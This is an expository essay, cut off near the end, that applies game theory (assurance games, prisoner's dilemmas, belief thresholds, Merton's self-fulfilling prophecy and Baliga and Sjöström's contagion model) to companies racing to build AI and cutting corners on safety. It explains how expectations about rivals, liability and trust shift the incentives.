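# Self-fulfilling races: when expecting rivals to cut corners makes cutting corners rational, and when norms or regulation prevent it

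## The basic game of rivals and shortcuts

A self-fulfilling race is a competition in which developers of a technology skimp on safety because each expects the others to, although each would rather be careful if its rivals were too. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Sociologists have written about a related idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy, since the 1940s. The pattern can arise wherever speed is rewarded and safety takes time, and in 2026 it became a public issue in artificial intelligence.

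On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies were improving their models faster than anyone could make them safe. By that evening Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Each of them still had to worry about the others. In July, 1,171 employees of such companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described every company and every country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the same reason when he said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is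 begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Is that a good reason to press ahead? It depends on what a developer stands to gain or lose in each case.

### Two developers, two choices

Suppose there are only two developers, and each must choose between careful development and shortcuts. Careful development means doing the safety work and accepting the delay and cost. Taking a shortcut means skipping or reducing that work to develop or release sooner.

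*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the careful choice for an AI company as testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being ready to delay the release or drop the project. Sometimes this work is mostly waiting, and the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off the first long stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

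Testing costs money, but losing the lead may hurt a developer more. The first company to market can win customers who later find it expensive to switch, and it can get scarce researchers and hardware before anyone else does. Askell and colleagues note that care comes in degrees, but they treat it as a yes-or-no choice to simplify the analysis. The table below does the same. It shows the payoff to one developer, whose own choice is on the left.

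| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 |
| Shortcuts | 6 | 3 |

The rival faces the same table with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented and have no unit. Each payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including revenue, reputation, and whether its product hurts anyone.

When both developers are careful, each gets 8. They lose the same amount of time, so neither falls behind, and both end up with products that people can trust. A developer that is careful while its rival cuts corners gets 0. It has paid for the safety work and arrived late, and the customers have gone elsewhere. (Zero is only the bottom of this scale. It need not mean bankruptcy.)

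A developer that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets 6. It arrives first and takes the larger share of the market, but it has not properly checked its product, and the gains from being first do not quite make up for the failures it can expect. When both cut corners, each gets 3, because neither gains a lead and both have an unsafe product.

A developer's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects its rival to do. Comparing the two numbers in a column shows which choice that is. Against a careful rival, care yields 8 and shortcuts yield 6, so the best response is care. Against a rival that takes shortcuts, care yields 0 and shortcuts yield 3, so the best response is to take shortcuts too. The developer therefore does best by matching its rival.

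An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by switching alone. If neither developer chooses at random, the game has exactly two equilibria. In one, both take care, and a developer that switched to shortcuts alone would drop from 8 to 6. In the other, both cut corners, and a developer that switched to care alone would drop from 3 to 0. If only one takes care, the choices are not an equilibrium, because the careful developer could go from 0 to 3 by cutting corners and the other could go from 6 to 8 by taking care.

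Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A race is self-fulfilling when the game has this structure and the players' expectations lead them to the worse equilibrium.

Both developers then get 3, when each could have had 8. Yet neither miscalculated, given what it expected, and neither wanted to build something unsafe. Greed or recklessness is sometimes to blame for such an outcome, but the payoffs in the table can produce it without either. One well-meaning developer can't fix the situation by setting an example if its rival keeps cutting corners, because it only lowers its own payoff from 3 to 0.

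### When shortcuts pay whatever the rival does

Now change a single number. Suppose that cutting corners against a careful rival pays 9 instead of 6.

| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 |
| Shortcuts | 9 | 3 |

Cutting corners is still the better response to a rival that cuts corners, since it yields 3 rather than 0. It is now also the better response to a careful rival, yielding 9 rather than 8. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which both developers cut corners and get 3, although both would still prefer the 8 they would each get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

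With the 9 in the table, what a developer believes about its rival makes no difference to its choice. Even if an inspector proved that the rival was doing all of its safety work, the developer would still gain by cutting corners. With the 6, the same proof would be enough to make the developer choose care.

Askell and colleagues discuss what raises or lowers the payoff to a lone shortcut, and so whether the number is a 6 or a 9. The payoff rises with the value of being first, and when somebody else pays for the accidents. Their example is a recall of Volkswagen cars over a brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers, and a company that does not have to pay for harm to bystanders will tend to spend too little on preventing it. The problem is worse when customers cannot judge how safe a product is, because they will not pay extra for a safer one.

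Liability law and the fear of a ruined reputation lower the number, as does the fact that most people at these companies do not want to hurt anyone. The value of being first is also uncertain. A company that enters late can learn from the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues concede that the first-mover advantage in AI may turn out to be weak or absent, and they offer their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. The choice between 6 and 9 is therefore a question of fact, and the answer could differ from one company to the next.

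Commentators have tended to decide which game this is by choosing a label. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the AI companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Connor Martin, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), called it "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" and explained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not exploit it. That explanation fits the assurance game at least as well, because in a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance about the rival would not be enough. The developer would also need a binding commitment of its own, or a penalty that took more than one point off the payoff of 9 for cutting corners.

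Anthropic wrote in 2026, in a passage that Lawfare quoted, that it expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The statement is consistent with the assurance game, in which a developer prefers mutual care (8) to a lone shortcut (6), but it is not strong evidence that developers are playing that game. Under either table, a developer that cuts corners gets 6 or 9 if its rival is careful and only 3 if its rival is careless, so even a developer that intends to cut corners has a reason to persuade its rival to be careful.

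### Merton's bank run

The idea that believing something can make it true is an old one. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave it its modern name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which introduces it with a parable about a bank.

It is 1932, and the Last National Bank is in good health. One Wednesday its president notices an unusual number of customers at the counters. A false rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay what it owes. But a bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound one cannot repay everybody on the same day. Depositors who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten others into joining them, and the bank fails. The rumour has become true because enough people acted on it.

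Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy roughly as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, and this new behaviour makes the belief true. He pointed out that this does not happen in astronomy, where predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. He also saw that the error is hard to spot afterwards, because if a rumour causes a bank to fail, the person who spread it can cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. Merton called the result a "reign of error".

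The sociologist Michael Biggs has since made the idea more exact in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), which breaks the bank run into steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws money. A second notices, comes to believe it too, and also withdraws. A third then has two withdrawals as evidence. To distinguish a self-fulfilling belief from one that was already true, Biggs asks what would have happened if the depositors had believed otherwise. A sound bank would have survived if its depositors had stayed calm, whereas an insolvent one would have failed anyway.

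The same sequence occurs in the assurance game. Two developers are careful at first, and each gets 8. The managers of one then hear, wrongly, that the other has dropped its safety tests. If that were true, care would bring them 0 and shortcuts would bring 3, so they drop their own tests. The other developer now really does face a rival that cuts corners, and once its managers find out, they drop their tests for the same reason. Both developers then get 3. Because the rumour has become true, the managers who acted on it appear to have been right, but if they had known the truth at the start, they would have stayed careful and kept their 8.

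If the 6 in the story were a 9, the answer to Biggs' question would change. The managers' belief would be just as false, but it would make no difference to what they did, because they would cut corners even if someone corrected their mistake before they acted.

Merton mentioned a case closer to a technology race than the bank run is, in which two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Depositors drain the bank directly, whereas a developer's shortcut affects a rival only by changing the rival's incentives, and only if the rival notices or expects the shortcut.

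A false belief about a rival's *motives* can start the process too. Suppose a developer whose own number is 6 assumes that its rival's number is 9. It will then expect the rival to take shortcuts no matter what, and so take shortcuts itself. Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven purely by profit in order to study the worst case, but they warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. Calling a race a prisoner's dilemma without checking the payoffs carries the same risk.

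Merton required the belief to be false at the outset, which does not always fit a race between developers. The rival's managers have often not decided what to do and are waiting to see what everyone else does, so a belief about their choice is not yet true or false. Biggs covers this case by speaking of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality.

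The other condition, which Biggs finds implicit in Merton's account, is that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief produced the outcome. Merton's depositors think they have discovered a bad bank. British drivers, by contrast, know that they keep to the left because other drivers do, so Biggs counts driving on the left as a convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI developers seem to fall between the two. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* understood that the pressure was mutual. An executive who sees only that competitors are reckless, and overlooks what they have seen his or her own company do, is closer to Merton's depositors.

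Understanding the trap is not enough to escape it. Merton thought that the circle breaks when people give up the belief that started it, but that this is hard because good will "cannot be turned on and off like a faucet". In the payoff table, a developer that understands the whole process may still face a rival that does not, in which case care still brings it 0 and shortcuts bring it 3. It needs grounds for thinking that the rival will be careful too. It need not be certain, and how strong its grounds must be depends on the four payoffs. These determine the developer's *belief threshold*, the probability of a rival's shortcut above which taking one's own has the higher expected payoff.

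## When a belief about rivals decides whether to cut corners

To work out the threshold, let *a* be a developer's payoff when both developers are careful, *b* its payoff when it is careful and its rival cuts corners, *c* its payoff when it alone cuts corners, and *d* its payoff when both do. In the assurance game, these were 8, 0, 6 and 3. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will cut corners.

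Care then has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, and a shortcut has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*c* + *pd*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* = (*a* − *c*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. A developer that sees a 30% chance that its rival will cut corners expects a payoff of 5.6 from being careful and 5.1 from cutting corners, so it stays careful. At 50%, it expects 4 from being careful and 4.5 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners.

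Each difference in the formula is the number of points a developer loses by misjudging its rival. A developer that cuts corners when its rival is careful loses *a* − *c*, which is 2 points. One that takes care when its rival cuts corners loses *d* − *b*, which is 3. Because wrongly trusting a rival loses more points than wrongly suspecting it, a developer should take care only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too. If each of two developers thinks the other is 55% likely to take care, both will cut corners and get 3 points, although both would have preferred the 8 they would each get if both took care.

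Game theorists call a choice *risk-dominant* if it has the higher expected payoff when the rival is equally likely to choose either option. Cutting corners is risk-dominant whenever the threshold is below one half, as it is here.

The threshold varies widely, even among people who agree that an AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) discuss a race between countries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint while the other side races. These payoffs put the threshold at 8/9, so a country should hold back unless it is almost 90% sure that the other will race.

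Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs to racing one argument at a time. They end with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs the threshold is zero, so any chance that the rival races would justify racing. They ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously, but that order includes the tie between mutual restraint and racing alone, which is why the threshold is zero. Their better defence is that *p*, the probability that the rival races, is not fixed, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

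### More than one rival

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the assurance game from the prisoner's dilemma, for any number of players, in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), an article about how much a society should save. Hammond's *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008) describes Sen's "isolation paradox" as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In Sen's "assurance problem", cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if every other player cooperates.

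That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and a shortcut by any one of them lowers the developer's payoff from being careful from 8 to 0 and its payoff from cutting corners from 6 to 3. Being careful is then rational only if the developer believes there is at least a 60% chance that all five rivals will be careful. If they decide independently and each has the same chance *q* of cutting corners, the probability that all are careful is (1 − *q*)⁵, which stays above 0.6 only while *q* is below about 10%. With two rivals the limit is about 23% each, and with ten it is 5%. Even if each of five rivals were 80% likely to do its safety work, there would be only a one-in-three chance that all of them did it.

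The calculation is probably too pessimistic about AI companies. Their decisions are not independent, because they watch one another and face the same news and investors. If all five rivals always did the same thing, the limit would rise back to 40%. Some shortcuts also leave the benefits of being careful intact. A small company far behind the leaders may skip its tests without taking many customers from anyone. If being careful still yields 8 when one of the five cuts corners, and the benefit collapses only when at least two do, each rival can be up to about 27% likely to cut corners before the developer should follow. The limit therefore depends heavily on which companies count as rivals.

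### Games that look like a self-fulfilling race

Several kinds of race look the same from outside because in each one everybody hurries and safety work suffers. The table compares four of them, again using invented payoffs.

| Game | Both careful (*a*) | Careful alone (*b*) | Shortcut alone (*c*) | Both cut corners (*d*) | Effect of expecting a rival's shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 8 | 0 | 6 | 3 | Favours a shortcut |
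| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 | None: shortcuts always pay more |
| Chicken | 8 | 3 | 9 | 0 | Favours care |
| Deadlock | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | None: shortcuts always pay more |

Whether a race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on *a* and *c*, the payoffs against a careful rival. The fear of losing to a reckless rival affects only *b*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, shows this with a simple model of superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get nothing. If one side builds it, either a catastrophe ruins everyone or the builder wins the prize. Against a rival that is holding back, building is worth the gamble only if the probability of catastrophe is below 10% when the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, or below 1% when it would be 99 times as bad.

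The severity of losing doesn't affect that calculation, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. Fear of losing lowers the belief threshold, which makes mutual care more fragile, but it can't raise a payoff of 6 to 9. People who say their country must race because defeat would be terrible have given a reason to race only if the other side is racing, which they still have to show.

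*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view of competition between countries. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so a country that slows down alone is always worse off. The formula has no term for accidents, so it leaves out the reason for slowing down. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by an opponent is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI is further off. Governments may well think that way, and one that did would see no reason to slow down even with proof that its opponent was holding back.

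*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, finds that countries accelerate when the first mover's advantage is larger than the perceived downsides of hurrying. When the downsides are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. That second result is much closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma in the title.

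In the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, a player has reason to be cautious if it expects its rival to be reckless. A technology race could work this way if accidents hurt every developer and a second reckless developer would make disaster nearly certain. With the payoffs in the table, a developer takes care if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to cut corners, and cuts corners if it thinks the chance is lower. Askell and colleagues note that trust has the opposite of its usual effect in games of this type. Reassuring a developer that its rivals are careful would encourage it to take risks, and a company might cultivate a reputation for recklessness to make the others back down.

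The last case is deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual recklessness to mutual care. A single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is an example. Two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. The game becomes a dilemma only because a private risk of ruin builds up over the whole race. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, two players who are always safe do better in total than two who never are, although the unsafe choice is still the tempting one in every round.

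Harm to outsiders can push a real race towards deadlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If most of the damage falls on people who are neither developers nor customers, companies could be content with a race that the public would want to stop, and trust among the companies would not help.

Rivals may also be in different positions. If cutting corners alone is worth 9 to one developer and 6 to the other, the first will cut corners whatever the second does. The second can work this out and will do the same, so both end up with 3. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe another mismatch, which they call "subversion", between a leading country and one that trails it. The leader expects to win and fears a catastrophe, so it pauses. The trailing country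 sees a small chance of overtaking the leader, so it races. Reassuring the leader would do nothing to resolve this.

### Four premises and the objections to them

Suppose a developer would rather everyone be careful than be the only one cutting corners. Its beliefs about rivals will push it into a race only if four more conditions hold: shortcuts save time, finishing early brings an advantage, a rival's shortcut makes the developer's own care less worthwhile, and the developer cannot check its rival's conduct before choosing. People have disputed each of these conditions.

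Some safety work causes little delay because it also improves the product. A chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers is both safer and easier to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that additional safety training never makes a model less useful. But companies will do this kind of work whatever their rivals do, so the dispute is about other safety work, such as a month of testing that delays a release. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety would buy more speed elsewhere, which is hard to deny and still allows safety spending to contribute something to speed.

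The claim that arriving early is an advantage has much weaker support. Askell and colleagues cite business researchers who conclude that late entrants often do better than pioneers. In AI, followers have some unusual advantages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a company can train its own model on a leading model's answers (distillation), and that a well-equipped state could probably steal the leading model. They also doubt that a small lead is worth much in a contest between states, since decisive military superiority, for instance, might require a much larger one.

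If they are right, the payoff to a careful developer whose rival cuts corners is higher than the 0 in the table. Raising it to 2 would lift the threshold from 0.4 to 0.67. Raising it above 3 would end the race, because care would then be the best response whatever the rival did. But managers act on the advantage they expect to gain, and many seem to expect a large one. The pressure can also persist if the race has no finish line. Askell and colleagues observe that companies may compete indefinitely just to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small.

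Liability is another reason to doubt that speed is profitable. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They see several gaps in the case of AI. No company can pay out more than it owns, so lawsuits deter disasters much less effectively than ordinary defects. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company.

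Customers who will pay for safety complicate the premise that a rival's shortcut lowers the return on one's own care. If they can tell the difference, a reckless rival ought to make a careful company look better. Tsoy's model has this feature. In it, several firms, such as travel agencies, build their services on one provider's AI model, and a firm bears the cost when the AI it uses makes harmful mistakes. A firm's profit rises when its competitors' costs rise, including the cost of their accidents. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits.

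This is the best case for leaving safety to the market, and it probably describes much of everyday AI use. It fits the companies that develop the most capable models less well. In the same analysis, the provider may invest too little in safety because its fees do not capture the full benefit of that work to others. Tsoy also limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. A travel agency soon finds out if its chatbot gives bad legal advice. But a customer has no practical way to judge whether a developer has tested its model for a rare and serious failure, so a faster rival may still win the sale.

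The remaining premise, that nobody can check a rival's conduct in time, matters more than it may seem to. If one developer could choose first, publicly and irreversibly, it would choose care, and its rival would do the same because it prefers 8 to 6. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would cut corners to get 9. Even late discovery helps if companies meet repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, because cutting corners now risks losing cooperation later.

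Retaliation has to come soon enough to deter a firm, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, and a longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would leave companies few chances to respond to one another.

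Inspection could close the gap, but Katzke and Futerman, drawing on research into arms control, explain that inspectors who see enough to reassure a rival may also see things that a state needs to keep secret. They think a ban on superintelligence would suffer less from this problem than arms control for AI in general, since a superintelligence project would be easier to tell apart from civilian work. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect. For now the premise holds in part, because developers can see what their rivals release but know much less about what they did before release.

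### What moves the threshold

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One changes the developer's belief, and the other four each change one payoff. Most of the examples in the table are adapted from their discussion.

| Factor | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* falls | Companies explain their release decisions and let outsiders examine their systems |
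| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for products they know to be safe |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | The winner has agreed to share some of its gains |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | Courts make a company pay for harm done by a product it rushed out |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Customers desert the whole industry if its products are unsafe |

In the running example, a one-point change in any one payoff (raising *a* to 9 or *b* to 1, or lowering *c* to 5 or *d* to 2) moves the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5. A two-point change in the same direction moves it to 0.67 if made to *b* or *d*, but only to 0.57 if made to *a* or *c*.

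In the prisoner's dilemma, protecting a careful developer from loss is not enough, because only a change to *a* or *c* can make care the best response to care. Askell and colleagues regard the stag hunt as the easier problem, since anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma will also solve the stag hunt.

Making a mutual race more destructive gives developers a reason to avoid one, but if they race anyway, because they are too suspicious or do not see the danger, everybody is worse off than before. Telling developers about the damage a race would already do is safer, because it also lowers the value they assign to *d* but adds no new damage.

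Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a developer learns that its rival has more to gain from mutual care, it should think the rival more likely to be careful, which makes care more attractive to the developer too. The same is true of motives other than profit. Hammond discusses how a "warm glow", the satisfaction people take in having done their part, can turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. If a company's staff feel it strongly enough, a payoff that an accountant would put at 9 may really be 6.

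Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven "can be self-fulfilling", and this applies even to a developer that is far from sure of its rival's motives. Suppose the developer would gain 6 from being the only one to cut corners. It thinks there is a 45% chance that its rival cares only about profit and would gain 9 from being the only one to do so, and it is certain that any other rival would be careful. It therefore sees a 45% chance that its rival will cut corners. This is above the 40% threshold, so the developer cuts corners too, even though its rival may have intended to be careful.

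Askell and colleagues recommend correcting beliefs that overstate how much companies' interests conflict, and caution against needlessly hostile talk about AI development. This advice is sound as long as those beliefs do overstate the conflict. A developer that mistakes a profit-driven rival for a well-meaning one gets a payoff of 0, but would have got 3 if it had been suspicious.

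## How doubt about a few rivals spreads to all

Suspicion also gives the suspected rival a reason to cut corners. The developer in the earlier example cuts corners because it sees a 45% chance that its rival cares only about profit. Suppose the rival is in fact well-meaning and knows that the developer is too. If the rival also knows that the developer suspects it, it expects the developer to cut corners, and its best response is to do the same.

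In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) prove the general point for two countries that each choose whether to act peacefully or aggressively. If either country's mistrust of the other is above the belief threshold, both act aggressively, even if everyone knows that one of them is peaceable.

A 45% suspicion is large. It is harder to say whether a doubt of only a few per cent can grow in the same way, because each side worries about the other's worries.

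### Schelling's burglar

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper by the American economist Thomas Schelling that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and so on. Schelling saw the same problem in a surprise attack between nuclear powers ("he thinks we think he'll attack; so he thinks we shall") and between business partners who each suspect the other of planning to run off with the money.

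He then tried to model the spiral mathematically, but his first attempt didn't produce one. In his example, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking alone, −0.5 for being attacked and 0 if both attack. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both know what that chance is. If it is 20% for each, holding back has an expected payoff of 0.64 and attacking has one of 0.4, so both hold back. If it is above 50% for either side, both attack. The fears do not build on each other, because either the known risk is enough by itself to make somebody attack, or it isn't and nobody has anything further to fear.

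Schelling could bring the spiral back by assuming instead that people may become more likely to shoot as their fear grows, without ever deciding to. A government that fears an attack may set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch by accident. Its opponent then has more to fear and makes its own system more sensitive too.

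### How a rare type can start an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that the spiral can arise between two rational players without false alarms. Their key change was to let countries differ by degrees, whereas Schelling's players were either sensible or irrational.

In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms suffers a loss *L*. Arming has a cost *k*, which differs from country to country, and arming alone also brings a small gain *g*. Each country knows its own cost but only how likely each possible cost is for its opponent. All possible costs are below *L*, so any country would arm if it were sure the other would. Almost all are above *g*, so almost any country would rather neither armed than arm alone. The rare country with a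 cost below *g* arms whatever it expects its opponent to do.

A country whose cost is just above *g* has almost no reason to hold back, so even a small chance of meeting one of these exceptions makes it arm. Arming then becomes a little more common, which leads countries with slightly higher costs to arm too, and so on up the scale, a process economists call contagion.

It reaches everyone if a "multiplier condition" holds. Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that a country's cost is *k* or less. A country with cost *k* that expects all those with lower costs to arm faces an expected loss of *F*(*k*)*L* if it stays unarmed. The condition is that

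*F*(*k*)*L* ≥ *k*

for every possible cost. When it holds, there is no cost at which the process can stop, and the only equilibrium is the one in which both countries arm. This is true however small *g* is, so an arms race can be certain even if the countries that actually want one are vanishingly rare.

### The same process among developers

To show this in the running example, suppose each developer has a private taste for shortcuts, *x*, which is added to both of its payoffs from cutting corners. A company with impatient investors might have a high *x*, and one whose staff would resign over a skipped test might have a low one. Cutting corners now yields 6 + *x* against a careful rival and 3 + *x* against a careless one, so the belief threshold becomes (2 − *x*)/5. The threshold is still 40% for a developer with an *x* of 0, but a developer with an *x* above 2 cuts corners whatever it expects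 its rival to do.

Suppose *x* is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2.2, and the two developers' tastes are unrelated. Then about 5% of developers would cut corners whatever their rival did. The other 95% are playing an assurance game and would be careful if they were sure their rival would be.

But they can't be sure, since there is a 5% chance that the rival is incorrigible. That is above the threshold of any developer with an *x* above about 1.76, so those developers cut corners too, and the share who cut corners rises to 10%. A 10% risk leads everyone with an *x* above 1.48 to do the same, which raises the share to 17%. Further rounds take it to 25, 35, 46, 60, 76, 95 and finally 100%.

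The developer from the original table, with an *x* of 0, starts cutting corners in the seventh round. It could easily have tolerated the 5% who always cut corners, but not the 46% who will do so by then, most of whom would have preferred to be careful. Even the 5% end up worse off, because they get at most 5.2 when everyone cuts corners and would have had 8 if everyone had been careful.

If *x* instead ranges from −5.8 to 2.2, the share of developers cutting corners starts at 2.5%, rises to 4%, 5% and then 6%, and stops just short of 7%. Each extra percentage point of risk leads developers within the next 0.05 points of *x* to cut corners. That slice contains about 1.2% of all developers when tastes span only 4.2 points, so each round of doubt adds more developers than the last. When tastes span 8 points, the slice contains about 0.6%, so each round adds fewer.

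Variety is not always protective. If 5% of developers always cut corners and all the others have an *x* of exactly 0, contagion doesn't begin, because nobody has a threshold between 5% and 40%. This is essentially Schelling's case, which is why he found no spiral. The table compares the three groups, first when developers begin by fearing only those who always cut corners, and then when they begin by expecting shortcuts from everyone.

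| Tastes for shortcuts (*x*) | Cut corners regardless | End result if developers fear only these at first | End result if developers expect shortcuts from all at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from −2 to 2.2 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Evenly spread from −5.8 to 2.2 | 2.5% | 7% | 7% |
| 5% above 2, the rest at 0 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Only the last row is a fully self-fulfilling race, in which the starting expectation decides the outcome. Optimism can't last in the top row, and pessimism can't last in the middle row because about a third of developers there have an *x* below −3 and would do their safety work even if they were certain that the rival would not. Baliga and Sjöström rule out such players by assuming that every country would arm against an opponent sure to arm. Their result depends heavily on that assumption, and whether it fits AI companies is an open question. A company that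 would rather lose than release an untested model helps to stop doubt from spreading, but only if there are enough like it and others know there are.

Contagion also needs doubt on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that one developer's *x* is 0, while its rival's is still hidden between −2 and 2.2. The rival can now expect the open developer to be careful, provided that the open developer expects the same of it. The rival will then cut corners only if it is the type that always does, which has a 5% chance. That is well within the open developer's 40% tolerance, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium again. One developer can therefore stop the contagion by making its own motives plain. This wouldn't have helped in the case at the start of this section, where the 45% suspicion was too large even before either developer considered what the other was thinking.

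### When talking helps

Two sides will struggle to remove this doubt by telling each other that they intend to be careful. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, every country wants its opponent to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so an aggressive country has as much reason as the rest to claim peaceful intentions.

They nonetheless find an equilibrium in which talk works. Before choosing, each country announces that it is either a "Dove" or a "Hawk". Countries with high arming costs, the great majority, say Dove and mean it. Those with the very lowest costs also say Dove, hoping to catch the opponent unarmed. Those in between say Hawk, because they care most about matching the opponent's choice and saying Hawk lets them predict it exactly. If both say Hawk, neither arms, because each has shown that it isn't a country that always arms. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm.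 If both say Dove, only a country with very low costs arms.

Doubt spread from a few countries to many through the in-between ones. Once those countries have identified themselves as Hawks, two Doves face a gap like the one in the last row of the table, and doubt can't spread across it. An arms race was certain without talk, but with talk the chance of one falls towards zero as the countries that always arm become rarer. An honest Dove will sometimes meet a dishonest one and suffer for it, but the risk is worth taking when dishonest ones are rare.

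This is an ingenious result, but I would not lean on it very heavily as practical advice.

The same model has equilibria in which everyone ignores the messages, and one in which the two sides stay unarmed only about half the time. The version in which talk works also depends on an odd convention, and it is hard to picture two AI companies calming each other by both announcing that they plan to rush. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a successful Hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control talks with it. Talk of this kind achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

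### Doubt about the payoffs themselves

Developers may also be unsure about something that affects them all, such as how much time a shortcut saves. We can add this amount, *t*, to both shortcut payoffs in place of *x*. Unlike *x*, *t* is the same for both developers, and each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. Game theorists call this a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that such a game usually has one predicted outcome, where the ordinary assurance game has two.

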